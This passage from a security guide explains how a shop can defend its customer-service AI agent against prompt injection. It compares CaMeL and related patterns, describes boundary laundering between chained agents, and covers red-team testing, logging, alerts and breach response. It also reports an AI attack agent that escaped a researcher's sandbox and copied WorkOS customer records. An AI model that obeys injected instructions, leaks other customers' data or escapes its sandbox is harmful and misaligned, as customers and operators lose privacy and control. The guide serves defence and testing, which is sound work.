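The labels deal with a weakness in the dual-LLM pattern. A hostile email can't add a step to the program, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Without step 5, a correct program would then send the packing list to the attacker. Willison, who designed the dual-LLM pattern, accepts this criticism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). He calls CaMeL the first defence he has seen that claims strong guarantees, and he likes that it doesn't rely on more AI to detect attacks.

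The CaMeL paper, as Willison quotes it, says prompt injection is still not fully solved. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and approval fatigue remains a problem.

### What CaMeL costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel, with attacks planted in the tools' results. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the figure for the original evaluation. The later results come from *SecureClaw* (2026), which reran an adapted version, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which reran the banking tasks with GPT-5.2.

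| Test of CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation, per Tallam and Miller | 67% | Not given |
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, policies off | 32 of 48 runs (67%) | 1 of 240 completed runs |
| Garby and colleagues, policies on | 18 of 48 runs (38%) | 0 of 231 completed runs |

Both reruns were done by researchers comparing CaMeL with their own systems, and the banking result covers only 16 tasks, each run three times. It is therefore uncertain exactly how much ordinary work CaMeL's protections prevent. But in both reruns, CaMeL with its usual protections stopped every attack and failed at most of the ordinary work, which would be a poor trade-off for a support team.

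In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack that Garby and colleagues studied, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in a program written for the task. Separating planning from reading should be enough to stop most of these attacks. The labels and policies matter for the other 47, where the program already contains a call the attacker can use.

CaMeL also costs more to run than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Based on GPT-4's speed, Tallam and Miller estimate that a request could take over ten seconds if the quarantined model has to read ten emails. Newer models may be faster. The delay matters in live chat but hardly at all in email.

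Better models seem to lose less useful work under CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks divided among several agents. Running each agent under CaMeL cut the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures came from committing to a program too early. A CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program, so unlike an ordinary agent, it can't add a step when a result is unexpected.

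Stronger models also need the protection less, at least on this kind of test. In the same researchers' version of AgentDojo, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the benchmark's choice of attacks, and that an attacker who adapts might still succeed. Their caution seems right, because other defences did badly once attackers adapted to them.

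### Where the separation can break

Connecting several protected agents can undo the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent coordinated a database agent and a notification agent, and all three ran CaMeL without extra policies. They planted an instruction in the database and asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack.

The first two agents behaved correctly. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The notification agent then wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

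The remedy is to send the instruction and the data separately, and to have the interpreter refuse any instruction that contains a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. All the attacks that succeeded with CaMeL on each agent came through the same gap. A company that chains agents together should look for this gap at every handover, because the sales workflow that PromptArmor attacked passed along a stranger's text in much the same way.

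Labels can also go missing inside a single program. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's interpreter updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. If a secret value makes the program skip the change, the variable keeps its "public" label even though it now reveals something about the secret. An attacker would need a suitable program to exploit this, so it's less urgent than a missing policy.

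Another approach, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), checks the program before it runs. It maps every path the program could take and tests that map against rules. If a path breaks a rule, the checker sends the path to the privileged model so that it can correct the program. The shop could require every path to a refund to go through the returns check first. A program that broke this rule would then fail before changing any records.

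### When the customer's message is also the request

CaMeL needs a trusted request to plan from, and Nikolaou and colleagues state that both CaMeL and their extension trust the user's prompt. For a customer-service agent, that prompt is the customer's message, which is also the text most likely to contain an attack. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) uses direct injection in its customer-service benchmark because users' text is the main interface in these conversations.

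If the shop treated the customer's message as the trusted request anyway, CaMeL would protect an honest customer from instructions in a courier update, but it wouldn't protect the shop from a dishonest one. If the message asked for someone else's address, the privileged model could write a program to fetch it. Only a policy, or a tool restricted to the verified customer's data, would stop that program.

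Alternatively, the shop could give the privileged model only a standing instruction, "answer this email", and let only the quarantined model read the message. The privileged model would then have to write a program without knowing whether the customer wants a refund or a delivery date, and it might write one that does whatever the email asks. Something similar happened when Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a task to read a file and follow its instructions. The program contained a branch for every tool, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose among the tools.

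A safer program would list the requests the shop accepts and the checks for each. Because that program would be the same for every email, a developer can write and test it once. The model is then needed only to identify which request the customer is making.

In this design, the shop's rules and the verified customer ID determine which actions are allowed, and the message only selects among them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a more general version, in which a monitor outside the model checks each proposed action against a policy and the person's authenticated identity, and lets it proceed only if the policy allows it.

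The patterns can still help the shop, though in different ways.

| Pattern | What it can do for the shop | What a hostile customer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Limit every message to actions on the shop's list | Trigger any action on the list, subject to its checks |
| Plan-then-execute | Stop a courier update from adding a tool call | Influence the plan |
| Map-reduce | Keep one attachment from affecting how the agent handles the others | Get their own attachment misclassified |
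| Dual LLM with restricted fields | Keep the message's wording away from anything that has tools | Supply false but valid values |
| CaMeL | Stop labelled data from going to the wrong recipient | Influence the program, if the shop plans from the message |
| Context minimisation | Keep the message's wording out of the step that writes the reply | Influence which action runs before that |

### One message through two designs

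Suppose a customer, Maria, emails the shop from her usual address. She says order 48213 is late and asks when it will arrive. She also asks for the home address of another customer, Daniel Reed, because the courier has left his parcel with her. Her email passes the identity checks, which entitle her to her own order's delivery date but no information about anyone else.

In the shop's original design, one model reads the email and has all five tools. It calls get_orders for Maria's order. It can then call find_customer with Reed's name and get_orders with his customer number, which returns his address. The service account has permission to read both records, so only the model's judgement protects Reed. Even if the model withholds the address, it remains in the context window, and a later message in the thread might get the model to reveal it.

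In the second design, a model with no tools reads the email and fills in a form.

```
requests:      up to 3 of [delivery_date, order_history, refund,
               change_details, another_person, product_question, other]
order_number:  up to 8 digits, or none
```

For Maria's email, the form contains "delivery_date", "another_person" and 48213. The shop's code rejects any form with values outside these limits. It looks for order 48213 among Maria's own orders, reads the delivery date and puts it into a prepared sentence. For the other request, it adds a prepared paragraph explaining that the shop can't share customers' details and how to return a misdelivered parcel.

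| Step | One model with the original tools | Restricted fields |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the email | The model that has the tools | A model without tools |
| Finding the late order | The model chooses the customer | Code searches only Maria's orders |
| Request for Reed's address | The model can look it up and has to decide whether to share it | No action exists for it |
| Writing the reply | The model can write anything | Code combines prepared sentences |
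| Injected instructions in the email | Could trigger any tool with any arguments | Could put wrong values in the form |

Restricting the tools would also have protected Reed's address, because a single model whose tools return only Maria's records couldn't have found it. A shop that can make only one of these changes should restrict the tools. The restricted form adds protection where those tools could still be abused. It stops Maria from making the agent send her own wording or a link from the shop's address, or persuading it to take an action with a convincing story. If an injected instruction made the reading model select "refund", the code would still require a one-time passcode and apply the refund rules, so Maria would gain nothing she couldn't get by openly asking for a refund.

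Prepared sentences can sound cold to a customer whose parcel is late. A second model could write a friendlier reply from the form and the delivery date, as in context minimisation, provided the software never shows that model the email or any text from the courier.

### Requests the form can't serve

The form works for common requests that need few details. It can't properly handle these:

- a complaint that depends on the story, such as a damaged table the customer would keep for a discount;
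- instructions in the customer's own words, such as asking the courier to use the side gate unless the dog is out;
- a conditional request, such as cancelling the order if it hasn't left the warehouse and otherwise sending it to the office;
- a legitimate request on another person's behalf, such as a daughter closing her late father's account;
- anything the shop didn't think of when it wrote the list.

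The shop can recover some of what it loses. If a customer mentions "the blue lamp" without an order number, code can give the reading model a list of that customer's recent purchases to choose from. The shop can send a customer with a new address a link to a web form that saves the text without showing it to a model. Product questions can go to a separate bot that reads the customer's full message but has no access to customer data, so it satisfies the Rule of Two.

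Employees would have to handle the messages that don't fit the form. If these made up 10% of the shop's 3,000 daily messages and each took two minutes, they would require ten hours of work a day, compared with 25 hours to review every reply. The 10% is a guess, and at a company that mostly receives complicated complaints, the form could serve very few customers. Such a company may do better with a single model that reads whole messages and drafts replies. The model's tools would be able to read only the current customer's records, and an employee would carry out any changes.

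## Testing the agent before launch and watching it afterwards

Any of the shop's controls can fail through an ordinary mistake, such as a query that leaves out the customer number. The shop can find many of these mistakes by attacking its own agent before launch. It will miss some, so it also needs logs and alerts that reveal an attack early, and a plan for how employees will respond.

### A copy with invented customers

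Testers need a copy of the agent that they can attack freely. It should have the same model, prompt, tool code and permissions as the real agent, but its database should contain only invented customers. Salesforce offers CRMArena-Pro, the simulated CRM from Huang and colleagues' study, as a service for this kind of test, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce reveals digital twin for business ops*. A small business can generate a few thousand customers with a script, including awkward cases such as two people who share an email address.

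The test copy of the agent should send its mail to a test mailbox and its refunds to a dummy payment system. A test server should answer and record its domain name lookups, because SalesBleed got data out through such lookups.

A poorly secured test copy can give attackers a way in. In October 2026, an attacker broke into Chainstack, a blockchain infrastructure company, through a monitoring page in a development system set up for testing. The page was open to the internet and still had its default administrator login, according to The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026). From there, the attacker obtained credentials that worked in the live system. The shop's test copy should have credentials that work nowhere else, and outsiders should not be able to connect to it.

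### Marked records

Some of the invented customers should be marked records, with names, addresses and order notes that contain strings found nowhere else. Nobody logs in as these customers, so no legitimate reply should contain their strings. If a marked string turns up in a tool result, a reply or a name lookup, the agent has reached data it shouldn't have. Giving each record its own string lets testers identify which one leaked.

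The shop can plant marked records in its live database too. Suppose it adds 200, about one for every 1,000 real customers. An attacker who copies 100 records at random has about a 10% chance of taking at least one marked record, rising to 63% for 1,000 records and 95% for 3,000. Marked records therefore work well for detecting bulk copying, but not for detecting someone who wants one particular person's address.

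The alert should check what the tools return as well as what the agent writes, because an attacker could evade it by getting the model to spell a marked string backwards. The shop also has to leave the fake customers whose records contain these strings out of its mailings and sales figures.

### Attacks for every entry point

The shop's inventory lists nine places where outside text enters: four parts of an email, chat messages, three CRM fields and courier updates. An attacker could use each one to try to read another customer's data, change another customer's record, get an improper refund or send a message to an outside address, which makes 36 combinations. Testing each combination with ten wordings, and running each wording five times, takes 1,800 runs. A script could finish them in ten hours at 20 seconds a run.

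Testing only the chat window would miss most of these attacks. tianpan.co's *Red-Teaming AI Agents* (2026), a blog post on test methods, makes the same point about feeding the agent hostile outside content. To test a delivery note, one tester saves hostile text in the note on an order, and another later asks the agent an ordinary question about that order.

Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* is a ready-made package of the benchmark that researchers used to test CaMeL. It doesn't include the shop's tools, so it is more useful as a pattern for the shop's own test than as a substitute.

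After each round, the testers read what the agent received and which tools it called, then rewrite the attacks that came closest to working. NIST, the US standards agency, lists adapting attacks this way among the main lessons of its experiments. According to tianpan.co, standard attacks in those experiments succeeded 11% of the time against an older Claude model, while refined attacks succeeded 81% of the time. Simply repeating attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

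At least one tester should be someone who didn't build the agent. The shop can give the testers the prompt and the tool descriptions, since an attacker may be able to extract both anyway. It should also withhold some attacks from the developers until the last round. Otherwise, the developers may block only the wordings used in the tests and leave the weakness in place.

### Scoring what the tools did

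An agent's reply doesn't reliably show whether an attack worked. The agent may write that it can't share another customer's details after already loading them into its context window. It may also say it has paid a refund that never went through. The test software should compare the database before and after each run, and record every tool call and everything the agent sent.

Each run then has one of four results:

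- The model made no forbidden request.
- The model requested something forbidden, and the code refused.
- Another customer's data entered the context window but went no further.
- Data left, money moved or a record changed.

The shop should report these results for each combination of entry point and goal, because an average can hide a serious weakness. If one combination worked in 25 of its 50 runs and the other 35 combinations never worked, the overall success rate would be only 1.4%, even though an attacker using that one combination would succeed half the time.

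Testers should also replace the model with a script that makes the worst calls it can. The script tries to fetch other customers' orders, use an expired customer ID, request the same refund twice at the same moment and add a recipient. This shows what a completely hijacked model could do, without testers having to find a prompt that hijacks it. The test takes little effort, and its results are more reliable than those of the other tests because ordinary code behaves far more predictably than a model.

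### Ordinary requests

An agent that refuses everything would pass all of these tests, so the shop also needs to test it on a few hundred ordinary requests, modelled on its real mail but with invented details. For each one, testers record whether the agent completed the request correctly, refused it wrongly or passed it to an employee.

The test set should include innocent messages that a filter might mistake for attacks. For example, customers write "please ignore my last email" or mention neighbours who took in a parcel. If a stricter filter cut the completion rate from 85% to 75%, employees would have to answer 300 more messages a day, which would take ten hours at two minutes each.

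### What a clean result proves

Suppose 300 attacks all fail. If each attack independently had a 1% chance of success, all 300 would fail about 5% of the time (0.99^300). This result therefore rules out success rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but the true rate could still be close to 1%. In general, zero successes in *n* attempts gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three.

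| Attempts without a success | Highest rate still plausible | Successes to expect from 500 hostile messages at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 50 |
| 300 | 1% | 5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.05 |

The rule applies only to independent attempts, and repeats of one message are not independent. If the 300 runs were ten wordings repeated 30 times each, and each wording always gave the same result, the test would contain only ten independent attempts. The upper limit would then be about 26%.

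The limit also applies only to the kinds of attack in the test, and a real attacker will look for kinds that nobody tried. More attempts help only up to a point, and few companies can make many. NIST describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, or about 19,000 per model. A shop with two testers can't make nearly that many. It gets more assurance from the scripted tool calls, which don't depend on the wording of an attack.

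### Which findings should stop a launch

The shop should set its launch criteria before testing, when nobody yet has a launch date to defend.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| A tool returns or changes another customer's record, even once | Stop the launch |
| Money or data gets past a cap, an approval or the fixed recipient | Stop the launch |
| Someone obtains a verified customer ID without the required proof | Stop the launch |
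| Employees can't switch off the tools or reconstruct an attack from the logs | Stop the launch |
| The agent completes fewer ordinary requests than the shop agreed to accept | Stop the launch |
| The model requests a forbidden call and the code refuses it | Launch, and watch how often it happens |
| The agent reveals tool names or writes something embarrassing | Fix it if possible; the shop decides |

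One success of the first three kinds in 1,800 runs is enough to stop a launch, because it means that a control in the code is missing or broken, and an attacker who finds the gap can use it again. A percentage is a reasonable standard only for failures the shop could tolerate daily, such as a clumsy reply.

A pass applies only to the version the shop tested, so some changes require a new test.

| Change | What to test again |
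|---|---|
| Model or model version | Every attack and every ordinary request |
| Prompt or filter | Every ordinary request, and a new round of adapted attacks |
| New tool or wider permissions | The scripted calls, and attacks on the new tool from every entry point |
| New channel, data source or customer-written field | Attacks from the new entry point on every tool |

The shop should set the agent to stay on one model version if the supplier allows it. If the supplier can update the model without notice, a daily run of 50 attacks and 50 ordinary requests should catch a large change in behaviour. The shop can also check its live permissions by logging in as one marked customer and trying to read another's orders. No other process logs in as that customer.

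### What to log

The code that runs the tools should write the log, not the model, because an attacker could steer the model into leaving things out. The model's account of its reasoning is also becoming less useful as evidence. Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* reports that agents' actions and reasoning are getting harder to see as models advance. A log entry for Maria's question about her parcel might look like this.

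```
conversation:     C-88120
source message:   M-301442, email, DMARC pass
verified ID:      51877
versions:         model 12, prompt 31
tool call:        get_my_orders
arguments:        none
decision:         allowed
rows returned:    2 (orders 48213, 48377)
recipient:        address on file for 51877
```

Recording the source message lets an investigator trace a bad tool call to the text that caused it. If a delivery note or courier update was in the context window, the log entry should identify that too. The shop should keep each email exactly as it arrived, including the formatted and plain-text versions. The row identifiers matter most after an attack, because they show whose data the agent fetched. Without them, the shop might have to assume that the attacker saw everything the tool could read.

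Text that an attacker plants in a record can stay there for months, so a shop that deletes its logs after 30 days may not be able to find where an attack started. Keeping logs of tool calls longer than message text is a fair compromise, since the messages contain more personal data.

The logs need their own access limits. Twenty, an open-source CRM, had a flaw in its AI agent monitoring in versions before 2.9.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-55583 Detail*. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-55583* explains that the code checked whether a user had logged in to a workspace, but not whether the agent's records belonged to that workspace. The shop should keep its logs where the agent's credentials can't reach them, and let only a few employees read them.

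### Five days at WorkOS

WorkOS, which sells login software to developers, discovered an intrusion in October 2026 because of unusual traffic to its CRM. The exposed system was an internal sales tool, not a customer-service agent, and the intruder didn't need prompt injection. But the tool combined data from the CRM and customer-support systems, so the case shows how long someone can have access to such data before a company notices.

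WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) dates the first confirmed unauthorised access to 25 October. On 30 October, the intruder retrieved records in bulk. An employee noticed unusually high usage of a connected system that day, but the bulk retrieval had already ended.

The intruder was an AI agent that a security researcher was running on ARTEX, a framework for automated attack tests. The researcher told WorkOS that the agent had escaped from its isolated test environment. An independent forensics firm confirmed that the researcher's agent was responsible. WorkOS has only the researcher's word that the data is gone, and Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* notes that the bulletin omits how the agent escaped and how many customers were affected. A shop that uses an automated attacker in its own tests should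 block it from reaching anything except the test copy.

WorkOS lists four gaps. Anyone on the internet could reach the tool's programming interface, the interface accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own machines, nothing limited the rate of requests, and monitoring didn't catch the activity soon enough. WorkOS says that closing these gaps would have mitigated or prevented the incident. This is plausible, since blocking public access to the tool would alone have kept this agent out.

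Query volume revealed the bulk copying on the day it happened, but not the quieter access five days earlier. An alert on the first use of the tool from an unfamiliar address might have caught that access. Chainstack also took five days, from 26 to 31 October, to detect its intruder. An operator shouldn't count on noticing an intrusion within hours, though two cases don't establish a typical delay.

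A rate limit gives the company time to notice that someone is copying its customer records. If an ordinary message causes the shop's tools to return two rows, 3,000 messages a day produce an average of 250 rows an hour. With a limit of four times that average, or 1,000 rows an hour across all conversations, copying 200,000 records would take more than eight days.

### Signals that should raise an alert

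Several of the most useful signals should never occur in normal operation, so the shop can alert someone the first time.

| Signal | Normal level at the shop | When to alert |
|---|---|---|
| A second customer's ID in one conversation | None | First time |
| A marked record in a tool result or reply | None | First time |
| A new recipient or server name outside the approved list | None | First time |
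| The service account in use from an unfamiliar address | None | First time |
| Rows returned by all tools | 250 an hour | 1,000 an hour |
| Rows returned per message | 2 | Average above 4 over an hour |
| Tool calls that the code refuses | A few a day | Five from one customer in an hour |

An attack is easier to spot from the number of database rows returned than from the number of messages. In the earlier worst case, the attacker's messages would add only 2% to the shop's daily total but would more than double the rows returned. Rows per message is also a steadier measure during a sale, when genuine customers send more messages.

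An employee may not respond quickly enough to stop an attack. In one case that Microsoft investigated, an attacking agent went from searching for leaked passwords and keys to stealing data in five minutes, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The software should therefore automatically suspend the tools in a conversation when any of the first three signals in the table appears. At 1,000 rows an hour, it should suspend them in all conversations. A false alarm will delay some customers, but that is usually less harmful than letting an attack continue.

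### What to do after an attack, in order

The shop should rehearse the following steps before launch, because an employee who has never used the off switch may not find it during an incident at night.

1. **Disable the tools and keep a human channel open.** The switch belongs in the code that runs the tools, since an instruction to the model might not stop it. Employees can't answer all 3,000 daily messages, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each. They can take the urgent ones while customers use the order page on the website, and a separate bot with no CRM access can still answer product questions.

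2. **Revoke the credentials.** Disabling the agent doesn't cancel a token that a thief has copied. After the Drift theft, Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reported attempts to use stolen tokens against Okta's own systems. The shop should revoke refresh tokens and suppliers' connections as well, then try the old credentials to confirm that they fail. It should disable the service account without deleting it, in case deletion removes the account's history.

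3. **Preserve the logs.** Someone copies the logs, the stored messages and the agent's current settings to separate storage, and switches off automatic deletion. This has to happen before anyone starts cleaning up.

4. **Find stored messages that could trigger the agent again.** The log identifies the text behind the first bad tool call. Employees then search tickets, CRM fields, knowledge pages and any agent memory for similar text. They keep a copy as evidence and remove the original from everything the agent reads. An old backup could bring the text back, so they also search any data they restore.

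5. **Identify the affected customers.** The list should include everyone whose rows the tools returned, even if their data never appeared in a reply. The shop should also check what the records contained. After the Drift theft, Workday searched its support cases for login credentials and promised to tell customers directly if it found any. Employees should reverse unauthorised changes to contact details before sending notices, or the notice may go to the attacker.

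6. **Notify the authority and the customers,** where the law or ordinary fairness requires it.

The shop can restore its tools one at a time, retesting each one first. After the Drift theft, Salesforce (2025) similarly reconnected Salesloft's other products but kept the Drift app disabled.

### The 72-hour rule

Article 33 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the company that controls the data to notify its data-protection authority of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If the company takes longer, it must give reasons. It doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A supplier that processes data for another company must tell that company about a breach without undue delay, so the shop should check that its agent's supplier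 knows whom to call.

The 72-hour period starts when the company becomes aware of the breach, which may be long after the attack began. On WorkOS's timeline, a company that detected the breach on 30 October would have until 2 November, eight days after the first access.

According to the Greek data-protection authority's (HDPA) *Notification of data breaches*, the notification covers the nature and scope of the breach, the categories of people affected, the cause and consequences, and the company's response. A company that doesn't yet know all this can send the information in phases. Companies have to document every breach, including those they don't report.

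The legal guide *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains that the company must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. That risk depends on what was leaked and who has it, as well as on the number of records. A thousand leaked delivery dates may do far less harm than one home address leaked to a violent former partner, which could put someone's life in danger.

The EU may relax these rules. In October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, announced its negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). It would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notification only when the risk is high, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). In late November, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) explained that negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts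 its own position. Companies should therefore still plan for 72 hours.

A notice to customers should say which of their data the attacker obtained and what they need to do. In *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), WorkOS warned that details from earlier conversations can make a fraudulent request look legitimate, and told customers to verify unexpected requests even if they mention a real colleague. The shop's customers need the same warning, because a thief who knows what they ordered can write a convincing email about a refund.
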